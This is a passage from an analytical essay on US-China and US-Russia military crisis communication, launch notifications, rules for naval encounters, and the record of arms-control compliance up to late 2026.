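Yang is a particularly useful man for Paparo to know, because he runs the Eastern Theater Command, which is responsible for the Taiwan Strait.

The main military result of the summits was a promise to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication. Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026) reported that the two militaries agreed in September to sign it "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributed a plan to speed up work on military crisis communications to both governments. But Diário de Notícias noted that the American statements after the summit did not mention the new mechanism, and that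 the Chinese announcement did not explain how it would differ from existing channels.

The delay since then appears to come from Washington. Kommersant's *SCMP* summarises a report by the South China Morning Post, whose sources said that Beijing had proposed the memorandum and was keen on it, but that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department could not agree on how much it should cover. The sources are anonymous, and they place the proposal after Xi's visit, whereas The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026) reported that the two sides were discussing better channels before he arrived. Still, the account reverses the usual pattern, in which the Americans press for a hotline and the Chinese stall.

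Neither side seems to treat the working group that met in November as very urgent. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) relayed the Pentagon's description of the meeting as annual. But China's defence ministry called it the fourth, and the first was in October 2020, so the group has met four times in about six years. The delegations' leaders, a Pentagon office director and a PLA senior colonel, were too junior to settle much. Analysts cited by Kommersant said the existing channels in general suit an accidental collision, but not a nuclear crisis or a confrontation over Taiwan.

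The meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump in Shenzhen added little. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) did not mention the memorandum. Vladimir Putin joined them there the same day for a three-way summit, where Xi called for crisis communication mechanisms, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The joint text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but did not mention hotlines.

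At the start of December, with a fourth Trump-Xi meeting days away, the memorandum was still unsigned. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) described military contacts as growing steadily but work on the document as slow. There was also talk of Hegseth and Paparo visiting China, but neither government had confirmed a trip. All of this is better than the silence of 2022 and 2023, but it is peacetime activity. The defence link also worked for holiday greetings, so routine contact does not show that the two sides would communicate in a crisis.

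### Why Beijing doesn't pick up

American officials tend to start with how China makes decisions. They say that its political leaders deliberate slowly and as a group, and that a general cannot improvise on the phone with a foreign rival. Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist at the German Marshall Fund, told Air and Space Forces Magazine that the Chinese system makes better crisis communication very, very difficult. This account is consistent with the day's delay in 2009 and with the duty staff's promise to Sedney that they would check with their leaders.

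Chinese law supports part of the argument. The constitution gives the chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, overall responsibility for its work, and Xi has held that post since he became party leader. The defence minister is mainly a diplomat and does not command troops. Wei had lost his seat on the commission a few months before the balloon crossed the United States, and he was about to leave office when Austin called. When American ministers call their Chinese counterparts, they may reach someone who can't decide anything.

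But group decisions are not always slow, as the Soviet Politburo's prompt reply about Afghanistan showed. Power in China is also more concentrated under Xi than it was in 2001 or 2009, which should have made answering easier. In 2023 Beijing did reach a decision, which was to refuse, and the Pentagon could announce the refusal within three days of the shootdown. Slow procedures explain a call that goes unanswered for hours much better than they explain a public refusal.

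Chinese officials give a different reason. They say the danger comes from American forces operating near China. In Singapore in June 2023, after a Chinese warship cut across the path of an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait, Li Shangfu said the best way to avoid incidents was for foreign ships and aircraft to stay away from other countries' territory. Foreign Minister Qin Gang had said that March that no guardrails could prevent a derailment if the United States kept speeding down the wrong path. On this view, a hotline mostly helps the United States, because it lets American forces take more risks near China and then lets Washington avoid the consequences by talking.

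If a hotline makes American surveillance close to the Chinese coast safer, China has less hope of making the United States give it up. This is a serious argument, whatever the merits of China's claims in the South China Sea, and the cases of 2001 and 2009 and the near miss before the balloon incident all involved such surveillance. But the risk also falls on Chinese pilots, as it did in 2001. Nor does the argument explain the balloon incident, in which the Chinese craft was the intruder and China still refused the call.

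Refusing to talk can also show displeasure. Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon's senior official for Asia, accused China of opening and closing channels for this purpose, and the timing supports him. Beijing cancelled talks after Pelosi's visit, restored them after a summit, and later skipped a meeting, again over Taiwan. Beijing came close to saying so itself when it referred to "the proper atmosphere." From its perspective, continuing friendly military talks after such a provocation would suggest that it did not much mind.

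The United States has also cut back military contacts in protest. After the EP-3 collision, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reduced contacts with the PLA and had them reviewed case by case. In 2018 the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise over China's military build-up in the South China Sea. Cancelling an exercise or a conference is a fairly low-risk way to signal displeasure, but refusing a call during an incident is much riskier because the other side may need the information.

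A blunter explanation from Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute fits the most cases. He told Air and Space Forces Magazine that the Chinese answer the phone when they think it will help them. In the winter of 2020–21 Beijing feared an attack and wanted reassurance. In 2023 it was angry, did not expect a war over a balloon, and had nothing to gain from hearing Austin out. Cooper's rule is somewhat hard to disprove, since almost any decision can be described afterwards as self-interested. It offers some hope, because it implies that the PLA would talk if it thought war was close. But it also implies that the PLA might ignore the call that matters most to Washington, about a danger that only the Americans have noticed.

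The unsigned memorandum may show more clearly which motive is strongest. If Beijing mainly objects to American operations near its coast, it will probably want the text to restrict them. If it now values a faster line for its own sake, it will probably accept a reply time shorter than 48 hours and name officers authorized to talk. Officials in Washington are reportedly still arguing over the memorandum's scope, and neither government has published a draft.

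## Routine notifications and rules for encounters

Many American calls to Beijing failed because a senior official had to decide whether to take them. Governments can avoid this by agreeing beforehand on what they will report and how their ships and aircraft will behave, so that a duty officer or captain can act without asking anyone. Russia has kept some of these routines during its war in Ukraine, but has dropped those that gave Washington the most information about its forces. China has agreed to similar rules for encounters at sea and in the air, but they have worked less well, and it decides for itself how to announce its long-range missile tests.

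### How launch notices developed

The 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement obliged Washington and Moscow to warn each other at once of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. It also covered planned missile launches, but only those that would leave a country's own territory in the direction of the other (Russian Life, 2009). The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea added warnings to sailors and pilots about launches into international waters. These warnings temporarily close off an area and don't have to include a reason. Neither rule covered a Soviet missile test that began and ended inside the Soviet Union.

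The 1988 launch notification agreement closed the gap by covering every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, wherever the missile is heading. The launching country reports the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile should land at least 24 hours ahead. A notice stays valid for four days, so a short delay for bad weather doesn't require a new one. For a submarine launch, the country only has to name a broad area of water, which reveals little about the submarine's position.

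Under the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists, these notices go through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, which Washington and Moscow agreed in September 1987 to set up. One is in the State Department and the other in the Russian defence ministry. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had wanted the two sides to use the centres to discuss nuclear doctrine and manage incidents together as well. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) cites CIA reports that the American negotiators proposed wider roles and that the Soviet delegation insisted on nuclear matters only. Some American commentators suspected instead that the Reagan administration had narrowed the plan to limit Congress's influence over the talks.

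The small role left to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC) suits a bureaucracy. The State Department's *NRRC Watch Center* describes three eight-hour shifts a day, with a Russian speaker always on duty and written procedures for handling notifications. When a launch notice arrives, an officer translates it and passes it to the Pentagon's command centre, among others. Someone on each side tests the line every two hours. Negotiators have already settled the format, so staff can send routine messages without new approval from their superiors.

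Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite two episodes as evidence that the centres reduce danger. On 11 September 2001 the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down, so Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the American centre to tell Moscow that US forces were on higher alert and that this was "not directed at Russia". In 1995, by contrast, Norway told the Russian foreign ministry about a research rocket, but the notice never reached the officers watching the radars. President Boris Yeltsin put his nuclear forces on alert, and he and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to order a launch.

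Gottemoeller and Zhukov infer that a notice sent through the Russian centre would have reached the right people. That is plausible because the centre is inside the defence ministry, but it is still a guess, since nobody has publicly explained the failure. Gottemoeller, a former under secretary of state for arms control, also once oversaw the American centre and isn't a neutral judge of it. Some specialists doubt that Russia was close to launching. Still, the Norwegian case is a useful warning that a government can send a good notice to the wrong office.

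### What Moscow kept after 2023

In its first year the American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with Moscow. Most of the later traffic between the two came from New START, the treaty that capped both countries' long-range nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026. Gottemoeller and Zhukov published the centre's figures for notifications under that treaty:

| Year | Received from Russia | Sent to Russia |
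|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,035 | 1,172 |
| 2018 | 941 | 1,479 |
| 2019 | 854 | 1,514 |
| 2020 | 825 | 1,295 |
| 2021 | 677 | 1,027 |
| 2022 | 891 | 1,182 |

Russia sent more notifications about its nuclear forces in 2022 than in 2021, even though it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine that February. Russian officers kept reporting to the United States while it was arming Ukraine. The increase doesn't show new goodwill, because the pandemic had lowered the earlier numbers.

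Russia stopped sending treaty messages in early 2023, after President Vladimir Putin suspended its participation in New START. Moscow demanded that the United States end its support for Ukraine before it would resume. Washington kept sending its own notifications until June, hoping to persuade Russia to return. Time reported that American officials expected Russia's total number of messages to fall below a tenth of its 2019 level. The only messages left were occasional launch notices and the routine traffic that keeps the line working. In November 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* reported that Russian officials still said they were committed to launch notification.

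Russia kept sending launch notices, which protect the sender because a rival who mistakes a test for an attack might shoot back. The treaty notifications it stopped sending mostly helped the other side keep track of missiles and bombers, so Moscow could withhold them to put pressure on Washington. This also hurt Russia, which eventually lost the American notifications too. If this pattern holds generally, Russia will keep sending the messages it needs a rival to receive and withhold the rest as leverage when relations turn bad.

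On 21 November 2024 Russia hit the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, carrying a non-nuclear warhead. The Russian centre notified Washington automatically 30 minutes before the launch, according to TASS's *Russia acted responsibly in warning US about Oreshnik missile launch, Kremlin says*. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said no agreement required the notice, because the Oreshnik is an intermediate-range missile. Pentagon spokesperson Sabrina Singh confirmed that a brief warning had come through nuclear risk reduction channels, according to the Kyiv Independent.

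Peskov was right about the 1988 agreement, which covers only intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles. Moscow still had a strong motive to send the notice. The Pentagon said that Russia had based the Oreshnik on the RS-26, an intercontinental design, so American officers watching the launch might have feared something much worse than a strike on Dnipro. Moscow had deceived Washington in 1979 about an operation already under way in Afghanistan, but this time it gave truthful warning before the launch, probably because American confusion would have endangered Russia itself.

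Half an hour's notice is enough to reassure a warning crew, but it is far less than the 24 hours' notice that Moscow must give Washington of a missile launch under the agreement. Voluntary notice is also easy to skip. Russia fired another Oreshnik at Ukraine in January 2026, and FDD's Long War Journal (2026) could not establish whether Moscow had warned Washington beforehand.

### China's missile tests

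China has no launch notification agreement with the United States. On 25 September 2024 it fired an intercontinental missile into the South Pacific, its first such test over international waters since 1980. It gave advance notice to the United States, Australia, France and New Zealand, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Conducts Rare ICBM Test Over Pacific*. Japan said it received none. Janes found Chinese airspace warnings issued only hours before the launch. The Pentagon nevertheless welcomed the notice as a step in the right direction.

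American officials were much more critical of the next test. On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the South Pacific. New Zealand said China had told Pacific governments two hours ahead (Hürriyet Daily News, *US leads international concern after China test-fires missile into Pacific*, 2026). A State Department official complained that Washington had received only a few hours' notice, with too little detail, and said this fell well short of the standards of the other four recognised nuclear powers (AsiaOne, *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test*, 2026). Japan did receive a warning this time, which was an improvement.

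Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of "double standards", since American submarines test strategic missiles every year. That is a fair reply to objections to the test itself, but it doesn't address the complaint about the notice. China never accepted a 24-hour rule, so it can't have broken one, but the State Department wants it to accept one. *China 'successfully' tests strategic missile from submarine over Pacific Ocean* (Ul Khaliq and Gokce, 2026) quotes the department's call for a regular arrangement covering every intercontinental missile and space launch. Washington has also proposed launch notices among all five powers, but they had not reached consensus by May 2026.

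China has agreed to routine exchanges of military information, though its reluctance might suggest a simple preference for secrecy. It has exchanged launch notices with Russia under a 2009 agreement. In the 1990s it also made two agreements with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan about forces near their shared borders. The governments promised to limit exercises, exchange data every year, reduce their forces within 100 km of the border and accept inspections. Gottemoeller and Zhukov say that China's government is unused to routine messages that leaders don't constantly oversee, but it can evidently agree to this kind of routine, whether or not each government kept every promise.

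The obvious difference between notifying Russia and notifying the United States is what Beijing expects the recipient to do with the information. During the 2024 test, an American surveillance aircraft went up to collect data on the missile and warhead, according to an analyst cited by the Arms Control Association. A full day's notice would give such aircraft more time to get into position. Russia can presumably collect such data too, but China is not building those missiles mainly with Russia in mind. Kühn and Williams (2024), in *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, argue that a notification agreement with Washington would benefit both countries. They may well be right about the danger of misunderstanding, but Beijing could still think it would give away more than it got.

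### The 1972 rules at sea

By the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships often trailed and crowded each other, and sometimes collided. In May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker scraped against Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Washington proposed talks the following year, and Moscow accepted in 1970. The talks took only two sessions of nine days each. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, credits this speed to naval staffs who handled practical questions away from political attention. Warner, then secretary of the navy, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement with Admiral Sergei Gorshkov in May 1972.

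The agreement requires captains to keep well clear of the other side's ships and not to hinder its formations. According to *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016), ships on surveillance must stay far enough away to avoid a risk of collision. Captains may not stage mock attacks or shine spotlights onto the other ship's bridge, and they use standard signals to show what they are about to do. A protocol added in 1973 extended the ban on mock attacks to civilian ships.

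The U.S. Naval Institute notes that the negotiators chose general rules of conduct over fixed distances. Fixed distances would have been easier to check, because a duty to keep "well clear" leaves room for argument over almost every close pass. The agreement therefore also provides for naval attachés to exchange information about incidents through the two capitals, and for delegations to meet every year to review them.

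The system faced a hard test in the spring of 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The USS Harlan County was watching Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea when, by the American account, Soviet ships and aircraft broke the rules six times in eight days. Two more incidents followed. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review, due in Moscow in May. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how a Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, talked his superiors out of it. Cifrino argued that a delay might let the Soviets claim that the United States had breached the agreement, and that the review was the proper place to complain about violations.

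The Americans went to Moscow but refused the lavish social programme outside the capital. Their hosts were annoyed and repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Their response suggests that the reviews survived because the participants saw themselves as sailors with a shared professional problem and could leave the invasion for others to deal with.

In 1983 the American navy secretary, John Lehman, said that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next annual meeting "and those practices stopped". He added that, after Soviet complaints, the Americans had changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. Lehman is a fairly good witness because he served in a strongly anti-Soviet administration and had little reason to flatter Moscow. His statement is also better evidence than a count of incidents before and after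 1972, which would depend on how often the fleets met and what each navy chose to report.

The Soviet Union made similar agreements with Britain in 1986 and West Germany in 1988, according to the European Leadership Network. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to prevent dangerous military activities by their armed forces more generally. That agreement covers interference with command networks when this could hurt people or damage equipment (United Nations, 1990). The annual naval reviews continued after the Soviet Union dissolved. American and Russian delegations were still meeting in Moscow in July 2018, four years after Russia seized Crimea, according to the U.S. Navy (2018).

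### The Black Sea collisions

On 12 February 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped the American warships USS Yorktown and USS Caron off Crimea. The American ships were inside the 12-mile territorial sea that the Soviet Union claimed. Washington said they were exercising innocent passage, the right of a foreign ship to cross such waters without threatening the coastal state. Moscow said foreign warships had no such right there. Aceves (1993) describes the voyage as part of a long-running American programme to assert navigation rights around the world.

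It is unclear whether this collision was a Soviet violation of the 1972 agreement, because the agreement dealt with the high seas and the two governments disagreed about whether the American ships were allowed to be where they were. A rule about keeping a safe distance also does little to restrain a captain who has been ordered to push a foreign ship out. The collision was still dangerous, and the Soviet captains plainly chose it.

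The governments dealt with the dispute by agreeing on how to interpret the law. They had been discussing navigation since 1986, and in 1989 they issued a *Joint Statement* guided by the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, along with a common interpretation of innocent passage. Both made concessions. Moscow accepted that warships had the right of innocent passage, and Washington said it had no intention of sending more ships on such voyages through Soviet waters in the Black Sea.

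### The rules between the United States and China

Washington and Beijing made their first maritime safety agreement in January 1998. Its title, as given by the Federation of American Scientists, indicates that it set up a "consultation mechanism". Officers would meet to discuss safety, but the agreement set no rules for how ships and aircraft should behave. The two militaries still had no such rules when the Chinese fighter hit the American EP-3 in 2001, after three years of talks.

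Twenty-one navies, including those of the United States and China, approved a voluntary Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea in Qingdao in April 2014. The code describes safe distances in general terms, lists radio phrases and signals, and discourages acts such as aiming weapons at another ship. That November, the American and Chinese defence ministries signed two memoranda, one on announcing major military activities and the other on behaviour during encounters. They added rules for aircraft in 2015. On paper, these agreements cover much of what Washington and Moscow agreed in 1972.

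Chinese forces have nevertheless broken the spirit of these rules, and sometimes fairly clearly the letter. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the USS Decatur near a reef in the Spratly Islands, forcing the American ship to turn away. China had already accepted the rules before the near miss in the air that preceded the balloon affair, and before its warship crossed an American destroyer's path in June 2023. In October 2023 the Pentagon released photographs and videos of Chinese fighters flying close to American aircraft and said risky intercepts had become much more common.

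Beijing rejects this way of counting. It blames American surveillance for the danger, and sees the Pentagon as counting China's responses while leaving out their cause. The objection has some merit, because the number of intercepts depends partly on the number of flights. Sending a fighter to look at a foreign aircraft is also normal practice, and classifying a pass as "risky" requires judgement. But video of a fighter a few metres from another aircraft needs little interpretation, and a pilot who objects to a flight can follow it from a safe distance.

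### Why the rules worked better with the Soviet navy

The American and Soviet fleets followed each other around the world, and each could retaliate in kind. Lehman's account of the annual reviews describes a trade in which each side wanted the other to stop something. Between the United States and China the trade is uneven, because American forces operate off the Chinese coast far more than Chinese forces operate off the American one. Beijing therefore has the same reason to dislike encounter rules as it has to dislike hotlines, since both mainly protect a presence it wants to end. Kühn and Williams read China's slogan that "crisis prevention should take precedence over crisis management" as a complaint about this presence. They add that Beijing has shown little interest in rules of the 1972 kind for East Asia, which is more consistent with its conduct than with the documents it signed in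 2014.

China and the United States also have an unsettled dispute like the one in the Black Sea. Beijing claims rights over foreign military activity in waters where Washington says it has none, and it treats some reefs in the South China Sea as its own territory. Moscow could compromise in 1989 because its global navy benefited from free passage and because relations were improving quickly. Neither condition has applied to China to the same degree. China also uses coast guard vessels and a maritime militia of fishing boats to enforce its claims, and the 2014 code for navies covers neither.

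The habit of meeting also matters. In 1980 Washington was tempted to postpone the review but attended, while in 2022 Beijing cancelled its maritime safety talks over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Legal form can't be the whole explanation, because the talks Beijing cancelled also rested on a signed agreement. But Cifrino's fear of a formal breach helped save the 1980 meeting, and Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, shares the common view that informal commitments are easier to drop.

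The contrast is smaller if one looks at Russia's recent behaviour instead of the Soviet navy's. In March 2023 Russian fighters dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and one of them struck its propeller, forcing its operators to bring it down in the water. This happened even though the two countries had half a century of practice at the rules. Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu then nominated the pilots for state awards, which is good evidence that their commanders approved. Moscow had declared the area closed because of its war and treated the drone as helping Ukraine, so the dispute was again over whether the Americans should be there at all.

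If the main problem is that the rules benefit China less than the United States, it may ease as Chinese ships and aircraft spend more time near Alaska, Hawaii and Guam. The PLA would then have more of its own crews to protect from close passes by US forces, and it can already raise such complaints at the revived maritime safety talks. If Chinese officers changed what they ask for at those talks, it would be an early sign that Beijing had begun to want the rules for its own protection.

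## Weapons limits and hidden violations

Launch notices and encounter rules leave both arsenals intact. A weapons limit requires the military to give something up, so it is a harder test of whether a government will keep its word. Moscow has secretly violated such limits more than once. Beijing's record is shorter because it has accepted far fewer of them. The agreements differed in how easily the other side could see a breach and how much the military stood to gain from one, and these differences partly explain which agreements failed.

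The inequality that Downs and colleagues' model produces takes it for granted that the victim notices the cheating. If the victim notices only with probability p, the cheat can expect only that fraction of the punishment, and the treaty holds only if

G ≤ p × L × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

If only one breach in ten is detected, the treaty can withstand only a tenth as much temptation to cheat as it could if every breach were detected. Governments don't calculate this explicitly, but the formula shows why negotiators argue so much about inspections. CNAS points out that states can sometimes do without inspections. SALT and the 1972 treaty on missile defences relied on each side's own satellites and other intelligence. The Washington Naval Treaty had no provision for verification, perhaps because governments assumed they could see each other building battleships.

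### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and bans developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors, but a government that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The convention also allows research on vaccines and defences, which needs many of the same germs and much of the same equipment as weapons work. President Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little use for them alongside nuclear weapons.

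Soviet leaders evidently thought biological weapons were worth having. In the early 1970s, around the time they signed the Biological Weapons Convention, they set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made real medicines but also developed weapons. It employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites, and its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, its deputy head, later said that one plant in Kazakhstan could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax in a wartime mobilisation. He also wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

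The Soviet armed forces ran their own laboratories alongside Biopreparat. In April 1979 one of them, Compound 19 in Sverdlovsk, accidentally released anthrax spores into the air. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. But two local pathologists secretly kept tissue samples from the victims.

American officials suspected a leak and asked Moscow about it in 1980, but they could not prove it, and some Western scientists found the tainted meat explanation plausible. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, led a team to the city in 1992 to map where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the compound, in the direction the wind had blown on a single day. Farm animals had died further along the same line, and tainted meat would not explain why the deaths followed the wind.

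By then the secret was already coming out. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, had defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, admitted that the military had caused it and that the country had kept an offensive programme. That September, Russia agreed to let British and American experts visit suspect sites. The visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its military laboratories to them. The State Department has concluded in recent years that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies. Too little evidence is public for outsiders to check the department's conclusion.

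The Soviet biological weapons program is the worst violation in the Soviet arms control record. It breached the Biological Weapons Convention for almost two decades, the breach was plainly deliberate, and Moscow lied about the deaths it caused. Pasechnik's defection did far more to expose the program than any provision of the convention.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edges of a country's territory, facing outwards, because a large radar deep inland could help guide interceptors in a nationwide defence. In 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Soviet territory.

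Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. American officials didn't believe this because it looked like Soviet early-warning radars. Moscow also accused Washington of breaking the treaty with its own radars in Greenland and Britain. In 1987 Moscow let US congressmen visit the unfinished building. Two years later Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the treaty. The Soviet Union then dismantled it.

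The usual explanation for why the Soviet Union built such a large illegal radar in plain view of satellites is that it saved money. Soviet planners had a gap in their warning coverage to the north-east, and filling it legally would have meant building in the far north, on permafrost. Shevardnadze said that the leadership had needed years to learn the whole truth. That was convenient for a reforming government to say about its predecessors, but it is compatible with planners having made the decision to save money and diplomats then having to defend it.

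The Soviet military gained little from the radar, which was poorly suited to directing a missile defence. The violation was still serious, and Moscow defended it with a false story for six years. But Washington knew about it before the radar was finished and could press for its removal.

### Intermediate-range missiles and the 9M729

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors from each side watched the destruction and visited bases at short notice. Some American inspectors lived for years beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and some Soviet inspectors beside one at Magna in Utah, to check what left the plants.

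The treaty's inspection rights ended in 2001, as scheduled, but its ban had no end date. Russian leaders were beginning to resent the ban because China, India, Pakistan and Iran were building missiles that Russia could not have. President Vladimir Putin complained about this publicly in 2007. Russia later developed the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile.

The treaty allowed tests at any range from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had tested the 9M729 beyond the treaty's range limit from a fixed launcher, and within the limit from a mobile one. Each test looked legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

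In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaching the treaty but didn't name the missile, and Russian officials said they didn't know which one it meant. After American officials published the name in 2017, Russia acknowledged the missile but said it could fly only 480 km. In January 2019 Russia showed the launch tube to journalists and foreign officers near Moscow, but a missile's range can't be determined by looking at its tube. NATO governments, which had seen more of the American intelligence than the public had, agreed that Russia was in breach. The treaty ended that August, when the United States withdrew.

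Moscow also complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. Washington denied this, but 16 days after leaving the treaty it tested a ground-launched cruise missile from a launcher of the same family. The test was legal by then and does not prove an earlier breach, though it makes the Russian complaint look more credible.

The strongest public evidence against Russia came in 2025, when Ukrainian officials told Reuters that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 km. If they identified the missile correctly, Russia's stated range of 480 km was false.

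Longer inspections might well have missed the 9M729, so they might not have saved the treaty. The resident inspectors watched a factory that made ballistic missiles, but a different company in another city designed the 9M729.

### New START

New START took effect in 2011. As The Kyiv Independent summarises the limits, each country could have:

- 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads
- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers
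- 800 launchers in total, deployed or not

Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could pick a missile at a base and check how many warheads it carried, which no satellite can detect. The two sides also exchanged full data on their forces twice a year and sent thousands of notifications through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres. Both met the limits by the 2018 deadline.

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia formally barred American inspectors and said Washington was obstructing Russian inspections in the United States, according to Daily Sabah's *Nuclear treaty’s expiry signals shift for world powers*. The treaty had a procedure for withdrawal but none for suspension, and Washington called Putin's February 2023 suspension legally invalid.

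Even so, Russia appears to have mostly kept to the limits. Chatham House's *The US and Russia's nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) found no evidence of large-scale breaches by either side. The most specific American doubt concerned 2024, when Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number", according to the US compliance report quoted in FAS's *The Aftermath*. The finding is vague, as one would expect after inspections stopped, because American satellites could still count silos and submarines but inspectors could no longer look inside missiles to count warheads.

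Russia had tried to conceal its 9M729 missile, but it announced its suspension of New START in a speech because it wanted to use the suspension as leverage. A few extra warheads would have done almost nothing for Russia, which already had more than a thousand deployed.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Russia had offered to observe the treaty's limits for one more year, without verification. President Trump first said this sounded like a good idea, then called New START a "badly negotiated deal" and asked for a new treaty instead. When a reporter asked whether the two countries had agreed to keep the limits in the meantime, his press secretary said "Not to my knowledge", according to TWZ, a defence news site. Héloïse Fayet, a French nuclear specialist, told Daily Sabah that the Russian offer left out the most important part of the treaty, the inspections. Her criticism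 is fair, but a cap that each side checks by satellite would still have been better than no cap.

### What has replaced it

No treaty has replaced New START. The day after it expired, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate", RFE/RL reported. He meant that China had to take part. Washington proposed multilateral talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Eight months later, formal negotiations had not begun, according to CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, whose sources said that Russia and China had largely ignored the American approaches.

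Trump, Xi and Putin did not agree on any limits at their Shenzhen summit on 19 November 2026 either. Their declaration contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). It promised the dialogue on nuclear risks and repeated the formula that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan and Gorbachev first used that formula in 1985, and the five main nuclear powers endorsed it in January 2022, a few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

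Trump told Fox News that morning that the Chinese were willing to stop building but asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons in return, which he said would be hard. Afterwards he said a deal on limits would be hard to reach but that he would keep working on it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says after talks with Xi and Putin a deal limiting nuclear* (2026).

Xi may have softened China's position slightly. China usually insists that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate, but the Arms Control Association noted that Xi did not repeat this condition in his published remarks. The omission is weak grounds for optimism, and when he met Trump in September, Xi had still pointed to the larger American and Russian arsenals, according to a US official who spoke to CNN.

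### China's few limits

China has joined treaties that ban entire classes of weapons, including biological and chemical ones, but it has accepted very few numerical caps. The main one is in the 1990s agreement on forces near the old Sino-Soviet border. China has never accepted a cap on its nuclear weapons, so it has no record of keeping or breaking one.

Beijing's stated reason is that its arsenal is much smaller, with about 600 warheads to the United States' 5,000 or so, by CNN's count. This is a reasonable objection to a freeze at present levels, which would lock in the gap, but a much weaker one to an equal ceiling. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (Rombach, 2026) cites a projection of about 1,500 Chinese warheads by 2035, so a ceiling of 1,550, as in New START, would hardly limit China for years. But accepting a ceiling would mean opening bases to inspectors, and a smaller force is more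 vulnerable to a rival that knows where its weapons are.

Even talks between the United States and China have been fragile. The two governments discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China then declined to follow up because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

### Missile exports

China's promises about missile exports have a longer record. In the early 1990s, Washington accused Chinese companies of supplying Pakistan with the M-11, a short-range ballistic missile. The United States and its allies had agreed on export guidelines, the Missile Technology Control Regime, aimed mainly at missiles that could carry 500 kg for 300 km. Beijing promised in early 1992 to follow the guidelines, and Washington lifted sanctions.

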